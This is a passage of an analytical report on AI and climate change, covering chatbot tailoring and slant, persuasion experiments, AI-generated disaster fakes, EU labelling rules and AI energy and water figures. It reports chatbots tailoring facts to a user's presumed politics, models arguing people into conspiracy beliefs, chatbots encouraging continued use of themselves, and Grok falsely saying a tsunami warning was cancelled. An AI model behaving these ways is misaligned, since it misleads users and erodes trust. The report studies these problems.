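The evidence also depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the answers. They also calculated a word-overlap score, dividing the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Averaged over all the questions, the score was 0.23 between the two sets of answers for the Republican user and 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic answers from memory. If tailoring showed up in vocabulary, the first score should have been higher than the second, so word overlap is evidently a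 poor way to detect it.

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models' answers change when the prompt opens with a line such as "I am a CFO". The models answered 17 items from a German government survey of environmental attitudes, which gives each respondent a score from 0 to 10 for emotional concern and another for beliefs about environmental problems. The shift is the distance between the pairs of scores with and without the opening line, so a model whose scores fall by 1.5 and 1.2 points has a shift of √(1.5² + 1.2²), or 1.92. Averaged over six professional roles, the shift was 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2.

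Claude's answers changed the most, and Global Witness didn't test Claude, so the Global Witness results don't show that only Grok has a problem. However, the two studies measured different things. Many of the survey items are opinions, such as whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. A model could change its answer to that question for a finance director without changing the figure it gives for sea-level rise.

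### Small policies and missing investors

Slant is harder to establish than tailoring, because somebody has to decide what an unslanted answer would contain.

Hamish van der Ven's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* describes a study of how four chatbots answered questions about nine environmental challenges. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions. They emphasised what governments should do and played down businesses, investors and social justice. They favoured Western science and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. Newer versions were as biased as older ones, according to Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*.

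For example, a chatbot asked about cement emissions might suggest efficiency standards, research grants and a modest carbon price. A fact-checker would find no errors in the answer, but the reader would not learn that banks finance new cement plants and could attach conditions to their loans.

Whether the preference for small changes is a fault depends on one's politics, since someone who thinks a series of modest laws has the best chance of passing would call it good judgement. The finding about business and investors is more serious, because a user who asks who is responsible for a problem needs to know about all the main parties. Global Witness similarly found in 2024 that some mainstream chatbots did not adequately reflect fossil fuel companies' part in climate change.

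Chatbots' answers may also favour the companies that run them. One of Global Witness's seven questions was whether the user should stop using the chatbot because of its energy and water use. Grok and ChatGPT acknowledged the issue but encouraged the user to keep using them. Only Meta AI suggested that someone with strong environmental concerns might limit their use.

### Rating the evidence too highly

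The IPCC attaches a confidence level, such as medium or high, to many of its statements, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. For *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang asked models from the GPT family to rate statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models generally chose higher confidence levels than the IPCC had, and the gap grew when Tamang told them to act as climate scientists. At least one model did not overrate the statements, since Tamang's thesis, *Climate in the Machine*, uses it as a baseline for studying the others.

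A model that is too confident about a climate impact isn't necessarily overestimating its severity, although Tamang describes this overconfidence as overestimating the impacts of climate change. If the IPCC has medium confidence that a region's wheat yields will fall by 10% and a model has high confidence, the model is too sure of the 10% but hasn't predicted a larger fall. Models may also just be bad at this task. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites another test in which four models matched the experts' rating of a statement only about 51% of the time.

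The IPCC's reports are an imperfect standard. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* compares about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's technical summaries, its summaries for policymakers and ten large American and British news outlets. The summaries for policymakers lean towards the severe end of the technical evidence, and the press leans further, though both stay within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. For example, if the technical text projected 30 to 100 centimetres of sea-level rise for some coast, a summary that stressed "up to a metre" would be accurate but would lean towards the severe end.

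A model learns from far more journalism than technical summaries, so its answers could seem alarmist compared with those summaries but unremarkable beside a newspaper.

### No single political direction

People on the left will mostly complain that chatbots spare investors, and people on the right that chatbots overstate the certainty of harm. Both complaints could be true of the same chatbot. Its developer could not correct both leanings by shifting the model left or right, because fixing one would probably make the other worse.

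The German survey's results were also mixed. Of the 31 models that Kunkel and colleagues tested without any information about the user, 19 scored higher than the average German on both concern and beliefs, and only four scored lower on both. Most models still fell within the normal range of public opinion. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference, although both Grok models were among the six lowest scorers.

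The models gave greener answers than the public in the survey, but when asked what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, most answered between €50 and €200, well below the €300 that the German Environment Agency calculates. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into the price questions, since models handle large numbers badly and may have misinterpreted some of the wording.

### Conversations that reduce doubt

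Many before-and-after experiments on persuasion are modelled on one that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. According to a summary by Schäfer and colleagues, short exchanges with GPT-4 in that experiment reduced belief in conspiracy theories by roughly 20%, and the effect persisted after two months.

Czarnek and colleagues applied the method to climate change in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*. Their 1,947 participants each described a reservation about climate change. The most common were that the causes are natural (15%), that the problem is overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%). The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss their reservation with a language model, to discuss an unrelated topic with it, or to discuss an unrelated topic with it and then read about the scientific consensus.

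The conversation made people significantly less convinced of their reservation, but reading about the consensus did not. Both improved general attitudes to climate action, though the conversation improved them more. Republicans' reservations also weakened substantially, but less than those of Democrats and independents. About 35 to 40% of the conversation's effect on conviction remained after a month.

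Not all of these reservations are mistakes. Believing that the warming is natural is a factual error, but feeling overwhelmed or worrying about the cost may not be. Talking someone out of those concerns is advocacy, not correction. The result is therefore only partly evidence that chatbots can make people's beliefs more accurate.

Hornsey and colleagues had less success with ChatGPT conversations. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that those conversations reduced general scepticism about climate change, but that the effect had disappeared completely after two weeks. The comparison group had read a press release about a climate science report. General scepticism may be harder to change than a specific reservation. In the study by Nyhan, Porter and Wood, the gain from reading news articles about climate science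 also faded quickly.

In an early experiment, more than 3,000 people discussed climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement with GPT-3. Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports that climate sceptics were disappointed with the chat but left it more supportive of the scientific consensus. According to Business Insider India, those who started out least supportive moved 6% towards the supportive end of the scale. Some of that change may not be due to the chat, because people who give extreme answers to one questionnaire tend to give milder ones to the next.

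### An ordinary chatbot against a web search

In these experiments the researchers mostly decided what the model should try to achieve. Remshard and colleagues came closer to everyday use by letting people ask their own questions about which personal actions reduce emissions most. They recruited 1,201 Americans who were already alarmed about climate change. One group talked to an unmodified GPT-4.1. Another talked to a version that had emissions data and some facts about the user, so that it wouldn't, for example, recommend a heat pump to a renter. A third searched the web without AI summaries, and a fourth did nothing.

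Afterwards, all participants ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions. Those who had done nothing misplaced each action by an average of 4.26 places, compared with 4.23 for those who had used the ordinary chatbot, 4.18 for those who had searched the web and 4.01 for those who had used the personalised chatbot. The personalised chatbot improved accuracy slightly compared with doing nothing (by 0.23 standard deviations), but was not significantly better than the web search.

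The personalised chatbot had a larger effect on people's intentions. On a five-point scale, its users' willingness to take feasible, high-impact actions averaged 3.56, against 3.36 for people who had searched the web. It did not measurably increase support for climate policies, but these participants' support already averaged about 85 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. The study measured everything straight after the conversation, so it can't show whether the effects lasted.

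For a company, the most important result is probably that the ordinary chatbot, which is the closest to what most people use, did almost nothing to make users' beliefs more accurate.

Personalisation can also backfire. Remshard and colleagues cite an experiment by Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes in which a personalised model left people with weaker pro-environmental intentions than a fixed message did. The details a developer chooses to use evidently matter. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon had a model reword the headlines of climate science articles to suit sceptical readers. Unlike Grok's tailoring, this kept the facts the same for everyone. In a trial with 2,000 people, the new headlines got more bookmarks and upvotes, especially from the most sceptical. Schäfer and colleagues add that the headlines also moved beliefs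 modestly towards the consensus.

### The same method can mislead

Models can talk people into false beliefs as well as out of them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory increased participants' belief in it. Afterwards, the researchers told the participants whom the model had deceived and gave them a second conversation that corrected its false claims. The experiments weren't specifically about climate, but the claim that scientists faked the temperature record is also a conspiracy theory, and I see no reason to expect it to be an exception.

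The number of claims may matter more to persuasion than whether they are true. Costello, Pennycook and Rand returned to their dialogue method in *Just the Facts* (2026), removing features of the dialogue one at a time with 1,290 people and testing a single message instead of a conversation with another 903. Remshard and colleagues cite this work for the view that such dialogues succeed mainly by supplying factual information. That is encouraging if the information is true, but participants who can't check it will respond to something that only looks like evidence.

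LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a much larger study, in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed more than 700 political issues, including climate change, with 19 models. Arguments full of facts and evidence were the most persuasive. But the more information the models gave, the less accurate it tended to be, according to a check of nearly half a million of their claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more convincing, while personal information about the user made much less difference. A campaign to spread doubt about climate change would therefore not need to know much about its audience.

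### What a company could measure

Tailoring is the easiest of these effects for a company to assess, because the test needs no human participants. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) offers a suitable design with four versions of each question. A tester could ask a climate question alone, with "I'm a coal miner", with "I think the warming is exaggerated", and with both. Comparing the answers separates the effect of the user's stated opinion from that of the chatbot's guesses based on the user's identity. The tester should repeat every version, perhaps 20 times, and count only differences between versions that are larger than those between repeats of the same version.

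The results should report facts and advice separately. A figure for sea-level rise should be the same for a coal miner and a climate activist, and any difference counts against the chatbot. Advice on heating a home should differ between a tenant and an owner. The company should also run the test with saved memories, which outsiders struggle to do. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu sent ChatGPT 20 messages opposing diversity programmes, but it didn't save the opinion, so they had to tell it to remember.

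A company must name a standard before it can measure slant. The IPCC's confidence labels are an adequate standard for how confidently answers state climate findings. For policies and responsibility, the company could count how often answers mention governments, businesses, investors and households, and publish the counts without claiming that the mix is right. Readers who disagree about what the mix should be could still see whether it changed when the company released a new model.

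Measuring persuasion requires a randomised trial with real people. Simulated users are no substitute, since Doudkin and colleagues found that AI models playing users were easily persuaded while humans hardly changed their views. The fairest comparison is probably with a web search, which many people would otherwise have used. The company should question all participants again after at least a month.

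To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. An effect of 0.2, about the size that Remshard and colleagues found, requires 400 people per group. If only 40% of that effect remains after a month, the difference shrinks to 0.08 and the trial needs 2,500 people per group, plus extra to allow for dropouts. That would strain a university's budget, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a trial that size.

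## AI-generated images and videos during climate disasters

A fake video of a flood can mislead people who never ask a chatbot anything, because it can reach anyone who opens a social network. UN News reports the co-chairs' claim that such videos can spread faster than official warnings. The claim is hard to test as reported, because it could mean that the fake arrives first or that more people see it. A test would need the times of the official alert and the first fake, and the number of people in the danger zone who had seen each by a given hour. Nobody seems to have collected all three for any recent disaster, though journalists and fact-checkers have documented much about the fakes themselves.

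### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. The day before, the news agency AFP found dozens of AI-generated videos of the storm, most with the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. According to AFP's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*, they included fake newscasts, severe flooding, sharks, and a woman crying for help under a roofless house. Others showed Jamaicans partying, swimming and jet skiing as if the storm were minor.

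Genuine footage of other storms circulated alongside them, and often did better.

| Video | What it was | Views |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok compilation claiming that Melissa was hitting Jamaica "right now", posted two days before landfall | Old clips, some from Oklahoma, Italy and Mexico | 1.8 million by 27 October |
| Top TikTok result for the storm for part of 28 October | Mostly old clips from other storms | Over 1.3 million |
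| Video with no AI label | AI-generated | Almost 500,000 |
| A roof blowing off a house, reshared on X | Old clip | Over 370,000 |

The first row comes from PolitiFact's *These clips don’t show Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* and the others from Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*, an investigation by European public broadcasters. These are only the examples fact-checkers picked, so they can't show which kind of fake was more popular overall. PBS News (2025) reported that a video of sharks in a hotel pool, another of a wrecked Kingston airport and similar clips had together drawn millions of views.

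View counts also don't show where the viewers were. AAP's *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* traced one Sora clip of a power pole collapsing in a flooded street to Facebook accounts in Australia and New Zealand. Believing that clip would not put someone in Sydney in danger. The clips that Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, kept seeing in WhatsApp groups are more worrying, and nobody outside those groups can count them.

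Dixon and other ministers held a joint briefing to give people correct information. TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen of the videos, and several accounts that posted little else, but only after AFP pointed them out.

### Wildfires in British Columbia and a flood in Nepal

In August 2025 the wildfire service of British Columbia, Canada, warned residents about AI-generated pictures of fires. Business in Vancouver's *'Stumbled right into it': AI images trick wildfire expert during crisis* reports that its journalists found more than half a dozen. Greg Witt, whose company had crews on the Wesley Ridge fire on Vancouver Island, mistook AI images for real ones and reposted them next to real photographs of the crews at work, according to PetaPixel's *Wildfire Service Condems AI Images Spreading on Social Media* (2025). If a professional with crews at the fire can't identify the fakes,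 worried residents are unlikely to. The fire led to evacuation orders for almost 400 people, but neither account reports that anyone stayed or left because of a fake image.

Within days of the flood on the border of Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026, officials had counted at least 616 dead in Nepal and close to 2,000 missing. A widely shared clip appeared to show a wave hitting a village street. Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* describes a man in the clip who briefly splits into two people and buildings that turn into boulders. Google's detection software then found the company's invisible watermark in the clip, confirming that it was AI-generated.

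Another clip showed a jet bombing a dam, and whoever captioned it told viewers to look at it "before they say it's climate change". The clip had been online since at least May. The US Geological Survey attributed the flood to the probable collapse of a glacier. This clip is closest to the Global Initiative's original concern, because the person who captioned it used the disaster to argue about its cause.

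### Do the fakes outrun the warnings?

In the clearest cases, the official warning came before the fakes. Forecasters warned of Hurricane Melissa before it reached Jamaica, and people used that time to prepare fakes. Phones around the Pacific also received tsunami alerts on 29 July 2025 before fake videos spread. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) reports that AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media within minutes and that many drew millions of views before fact-checkers could respond. An earthquake caused that tsunami, so it wasn't a climate disaster, but the sequence probably holds for storms too, because people who make fakes for views need an audience and an official alert sends millions of people looking for pictures.

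Official warnings can't arrive before a fake alert when the storm is invented, because there is nothing to warn about. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a run of viral AI videos with alarming weather alerts, each for a single US state. Such videos may also do more lasting damage than a fake shark video, because someone who has prepared for two invented storms may ignore the third alert, even if it is real.

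The co-chairs' claim has better support if "faster" means "to more people". *Extreme Weather*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, identified 300 false or misleading posts about extreme weather, with 221 million views in total. According to an account of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 received 408 million views on X, more than information from ten key emergency outlets received there. But Jones made his claims in words, for example that the US disaster agency was confiscating food. The comparison also leaves out alerts sent to phones, which X doesn't count. It therefore supports a claim about false posts on one network, but provides little evidence about AI-generated images.

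### Which harms have happened

A false picture of danger can waste money and time even when nobody is hurt. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in north-west England, a fake image showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains to check the bridge, delaying dozens of services, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025). The company was right to check, and it would have to do the same if a convincing image showed flood damage to a bridge. During Hurricane Melissa, the documented effect was mostly misplaced sympathy. Viewers prayed for the woman under the roofless house and asked whether anyone had helped a man being swept away in a Sora video.

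A false all-clear could be deadlier, since it might persuade someone to stay at home. The Melissa videos offered this kind of false reassurance by showing jet skiers and an old man shouting that he would not "move for a little breeze". Some commenters asked about the man's property. Amy McGovern, a meteorologist at the University of Oklahoma, told AFP that such content will "eventually" lead to deaths. Her forecast is plausible, but there is no documented case from Melissa of someone who stayed because of a video. The best example of a false all-clear from AI involved text. News outlets reported that during the July 2025 tsunami alert, Grok told users that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled while it was still in force.

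AI-generated fakes have misdirected emergency crews, though the clear cases involve everyday emergencies rather than climate disasters. Four fire trucks in Manila responded to a supposed lorry fire and found the lorry intact, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1197*. In OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026), police searched the Yellow River for a man who had sent his wife a fake photo of himself in the water. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that hoaxers in the United States now use synthetic voices and sound effects to make believable emergency calls. Such fakes would do more harm during a flood, because crews are scarce and dispatchers have no time to check reports.

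The evidence from actual floods and storms is thinner. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026) reports that AI-made rumours disrupted emergency work, but a language model wrote the summary, which gives no example of a crew going to the wrong place. Officials in Fannin County, Georgia, complained in November 2026 that AI-generated misinformation was complicating their recovery from a flood, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026).

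The last harm, still mostly a fear, is that people will dismiss real footage as fake. A family stranded on a roof might post a real video and be told it's obviously AI. Official advice to distrust videos and listen only to official channels is sensible, but it makes that response more likely.

Fact-checkers disagreed about a clip attributed to the Nepal flood, in which an elephant rescues a drowning man. Atkinson treats it as a real incident from floods in the Indian state of Assam. Borkotoky (2026), in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, relays another team's findings that the clip shows physically impossible details and that a detection tool flagged it as AI-generated. The second account is probably right, because that team examined the footage, while Atkinson cites only the captions of earlier posts. Both accounts found that the clip was online by 9 August, more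 than two weeks before the Nepal flood, so it can't show that flood.

### Old footage is still the easier fake

People faked images of disasters long before they had AI. CBS News reports that an edited picture of a shark swimming along a flooded motorway has reappeared repeatedly during hurricanes since at least 2011. Borkotoky writes that the fakes from Nepal were "not all, or even mostly, machine-made". AI detectors would not have caught a video said to show the bodies of flood victims in Assam in July 2026, because it was a staged scene that its creator had uploaded with a laughing emoji more than two weeks before the flooding began.

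Reposting an old clip is free, and the clip looks convincing because it is real footage. But a fact-checker can often expose it in minutes with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online. A newly generated video has no earlier copies. Its maker can also fit it to the event, as with the strong Jamaican accents in the Hurricane Melissa videos, whereas reposted footage can contain details that reveal its origin, such as an American flag in the background. AI generators are therefore most useful for making fakes when real footage is scarce. In Jamaica, power cuts kept many residents from posting, and fake videos circulated in place of the footage they might have shared.

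Some of the most damaging rumours don't need images. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that after the 2023 Maui wildfires, accounts claimed the US disaster agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. Anyone who believed this had a reason not to apply. A remedy aimed only at AI images would miss that rumour, the staged bodies and the two most-viewed compilations from Melissa.

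Chinese police punish people for false disaster posts whether or not they used AI. *AI合成、旧视频拼接！这些灾害新闻全是假的* (2026), from 央广网, the website of China's national radio, lists penalties from July 2026 for a man who used AI to add damage to a photograph of a shop and blamed a typhoon, a man who passed off an old flood video as new, and someone who wrote that a tornado had killed eight people. This broad approach addresses the whole problem, but it could also penalize accurate posts. One complaint about the tornado post was that no official source had verified it, which would also be true of an accurate death toll posted by a witness before the government was ready to announce one.

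### Visible labels and invisible watermarks

A visible label is a notice or logo that anyone can see. Sora's logo moved around the screen, which made it harder to crop out, but the Miami Herald found Hurricane Melissa videos with the watermark cropped or blurred. A written notice is even easier to lose. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* traced an aerial view of the storm to an account whose caption said it was a simulation, but the caption is lost when somebody downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. Corrections can also be attached to only one copy of a video. The Associated Press (2025) found a user-written note on one copy of the shark video on X, but people who saw the video on TikTok would not have seen the note.

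The more basic problem is that people overlook labels. Many commenters believed the Hurricane Melissa videos were real even though the Sora logo was visible. The logo only helps viewers who know that Sora is a video generator, so the words "made with AI" would probably work better.

Matching software can detect an invisible watermark, so identifying an AI-generated image doesn't depend on the viewer. Google's version, SynthID, slightly changes the pixels as the generator creates a picture. The changes form a pattern across the whole image, so the watermark usually survives cropping and compression. SynthID identified both the village clip from Nepal and the unlabelled Melissa video with almost 500,000 views.

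Finding no watermark in a clip is only weak evidence that it is real. Suppose a fact-checker has 100 suspicious clips, of which 40 are AI-generated, and half of those 40 come from generators whose watermark the software can read. Even if the software makes no mistakes, it detects only 20 of the fakes, and the other 20 remain among the 80 clips with no detected watermark. A fact-checker who assumed those 80 were real would be wrong about a quarter of them. Developers could reduce this error by agreeing on a common detector, though people can also run a generator on their own computer and switch the watermark off.

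### Signed records of origin

A signed record helps honest people show where a file came from. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA. When someone takes a photograph, a compatible camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The camera combines the hash with details such as the time and the device, and signs the result with a secret key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a public key. If either fails to match, someone has changed the file or the record. AI generators can also sign their output and label it as artificial.

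Signing clips in the camera is the only technical remedy that helps against old footage, because a signed clip carries its recording date, though clips from before such cameras existed have no record. A signature could also protect real footage, such as a clip of a family stranded on a roof, from being called fake. But screenshots and screen recordings lose the record, and most phones in use probably don't create one. A missing record is therefore no reason for suspicion, and it would be cruel to treat it as one during a flood. Nor does a signature prove that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

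Platforms are the weakest point because they often delete such records when they process an upload. Their labelling rules are also unreliable. TikTok required users to disclose realistic AI-generated videos, but only some of those AFP found there during Hurricane Melissa had a label. AFP found a few more on Facebook and Instagram, although their owner, Meta, also requires labels on photorealistic AI videos. Because AFP was looking for fakes rather than auditing the platforms, its findings don't show how often the rules fail.

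### Warnings that don't pass through a feed

Emergency agencies can also use cell broadcast to warn people without competing with fake images and videos on social media. Phone masts send one message to every compatible phone in range, with a distinctive sound. The agency doesn't need phone numbers, heavy network traffic doesn't slow the message down, and its reach doesn't depend on an algorithm. Cell broadcast can fail, however, where the storm has already brought down the mast.

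Disaster researchers have long found that most people look for confirmation before acting on an alert, by ringing a relative, looking out of the window or, now, opening a social network. A video of neighbours on jet skis could affect their decision at that point. Agencies should therefore say in each alert where people can check it, and keep their own current pictures there. British Columbia's wildfire service did some of this by directing people to its app, the Prince George Citizen reports, though some people who commented on its warning also wanted better communication from the government. Agencies can also prepare for common fakes. Fake images of sharks circulate in nearly every hurricane, so forecasters can warn people about them the day before.

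### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires two of these remedies. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must tell people when an image, video or audio recording is a deepfake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) specify that the deployer's label must be visible or audible without special tools, so the provider's invisible watermark is not enough.

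The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. On a narrow reading, this might not cover a flood that never happened in a village that doesn't exist. The Commission's guidelines include events that could plausibly have existed and exclude only the plainly impossible, such as elephants driving cars. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

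The EU AI Act's duties to mark and label AI-generated content apply from 2 August 2026. A month earlier, EU lawmakers extended the deadline for machine-readable marks to 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market before 2 August (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They did not extend the deadline for deployers to add visible labels. When the Nepal flood struck on 26 August, professional deployers covered by the Act therefore had to label fake videos of it, but providers of older generators did not yet have to add machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission finalised on 10 June, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

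The largest gap in the labelling duty is personal use. Someone who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, and the Commission gives this case as an example. An account that regularly earns money from its videos counts as professional, so the duty should cover many of the disaster channels that appear with every storm. It can also cover channels outside the EU if they foresee an audience in the EU. A national authority would still have to find out who runs an anonymous account and whether it makes money.

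Platforms and people who only pass on someone else's video are not deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. Even if a developer watermarks a fake flood video and the person who made it labels it, as the law requires, the copy that reaches residents might show no label.

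## What is known about AI's own energy, carbon, water and land use

According to UN News, the co-chairs complain that the public lacks the data to judge AI's climate impact. They are about half right. Reasonable figures are public for the electricity used by a short chatbot answer, and several large technology companies publish yearly totals. But outsiders can only guess how much of those totals comes from AI, how much electricity training a current model uses, or how much an AI agent uses in a day of work.

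### What each footprint counts

The energy used for a single AI answer is usually given in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt LED bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour. The figure for an answer depends on which equipment is counted, as Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed for Google's chatbot, Gemini, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. A typical text prompt took 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of the data centres. It took 0.24 Wh when they added ordinary processors and memory, idle reserve machines, cooling and power conversion, and averaged over all the data centres.

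The energy a prompt uses also depends on the data centre that runs it. A data centre's power usage effectiveness is its total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google averages 1.09. Its chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), cites an industry survey average of 1.54 in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. At 1.54, the same prompt would take about 0.34 Wh.

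The carbon count for the energy that Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought in 2025 varies greatly with the method used. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives 15.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on local grids (the "location-based" figure) and 2.8 million after credit for clean-energy purchases (the "market-based" figure).

Alphabet also reports that all its electricity came from renewable sources, but it matches purchases to use over a whole year and across the whole world, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortage in another. Under the stricter market-based accounts, clean-energy purchases cut reported emissions by 93% in North America but only 16% in the Asia-Pacific region. Google's strictest measure compares supply and use hour by hour on each grid. By that measure, 65% of its data centres' electricity was carbon-free in 2025,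 slightly less than the year before (S&P Global, 2026).

"Withdrawal" is all the water a company takes in, and "consumption" is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Alphabet withdrew about 56 billion litres in 2025 and consumed 41 billion. Neither figure includes water evaporated by the power stations that supply its electricity. A change in how a company calculates its water use can also look like a saving. Microsoft's reported use fell from almost 8 billion litres in 2023 to almost 6 billion in 2024, but Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* points out that the company had switched from direct measurements to estimates.

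Land is the least documented of the four. Alphabet's reviewed figures for 2025, for example, include no land area. A large campus may cover only one or two square kilometres, but its power supply can need far more. In sunny parts of the United States, roughly 10 square kilometres of solar farm generate a terawatt-hour (TWh) a year. Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, so running them entirely on such farms would take more than 400 square kilometres.

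### What three developers have disclosed

Three developers have published figures for the environmental impact of a single AI answer. The French company Mistral published its figures in July 2025 and Google followed in August, both explaining how they got them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two numbers in a June 2025 blog post without explaining how he got them.

| | Google: median Gemini text prompt | Mistral: answer of 400 tokens | OpenAI: average ChatGPT query |
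|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given | 0.34 Wh |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not given |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 0.3 mL |
| Carbon accounting | After clean-energy purchases | Local grid | Not applicable |
| Making the hardware | In the carbon figure | Included | Not stated |
| Training | Left out | Reported separately | Not stated |

(Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes, and 400 of them make about 300 English words.)

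Mistral's answer seems to emit 38 times as much carbon as Google's, but some of that difference comes from how emissions are counted. Google assumed 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which accounts for its clean-energy purchases. Using its local-grid figure of 345 grams would raise the estimate for its prompt from 0.03 to about 0.09 grams and reduce the difference to a factor of 12. The water figures differ even more, by a factor of about 170. Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, whereas Mistral's life-cycle method also includes water used further up the supply chain.

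The rest of the difference may be real. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers Mistral Large 2, one of the company's biggest models, and reports that a model's impact grows roughly in proportion to its size. Two outside consultancies reviewed the study, but the company called it a first approximation because there is no reliable inventory of what goes into making an AI chip. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on the study, also found that hardware accounts for a significant share of the footprint and is hard to measure.

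Mistral also published a combined total for training the model and 18 months of use, which came to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. The carbon total equals the emissions from about 18 billion of the model's 400-token answers. Because training and use aren't separated, readers can't work out how much training adds to each answer. Mistral recommended that developers internally track the share of total impact that comes from use, but left publishing it optional.

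Google's figure has a different limitation because it is a median. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. If 99 prompts take 0.24 Wh each and one takes 24 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is about 0.48 Wh. The median describes typical use quite well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts will probably underestimate total energy use.

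The energy used by Google's median prompt had also fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, so it must have been about 8 Wh in May 2024. The researcher Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request, which people now mock, was less than half of that, although it is far too high for a short answer today.

### What has come out since

Estimates of the energy used per short answer now agree fairly well. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to count the same equipment. Five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots were then within a factor of 1.8 of one another, with a reference value of 0.34 Wh.

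Efforts to get figures from developers have made much less progress. Bahi, who began searching in late October 2026, lists figures from only the same three companies, all from mid-2025. Google still uses its May 2025 analysis on its sustainability website and warns that the energy per prompt may change as new models arrive. None of the three published figures therefore describes one of today's leading models.

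Bahi's list of developers that have disclosed a figure per answer does not include Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or DeepSeek. Bahi doesn't claim that the list is complete, but a well-known disclosure by any of them would have been hard to miss. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish yearly environmental reports for the whole company. Meta has also published training emissions for some of its open models. For the Llama 3.1 family, it reported 11,390 tonnes based on the local grid's emissions, and zero after counting clean-energy purchases.

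### Ten billion prompts a day

If a billion people each sent Gemini ten median prompts a day, at 0.24 Wh per prompt, the prompts would use 2.4 million kWh a day, or 0.88 TWh a year. That would be equal to 2% of the 44 TWh of energy Alphabet used in 2025.

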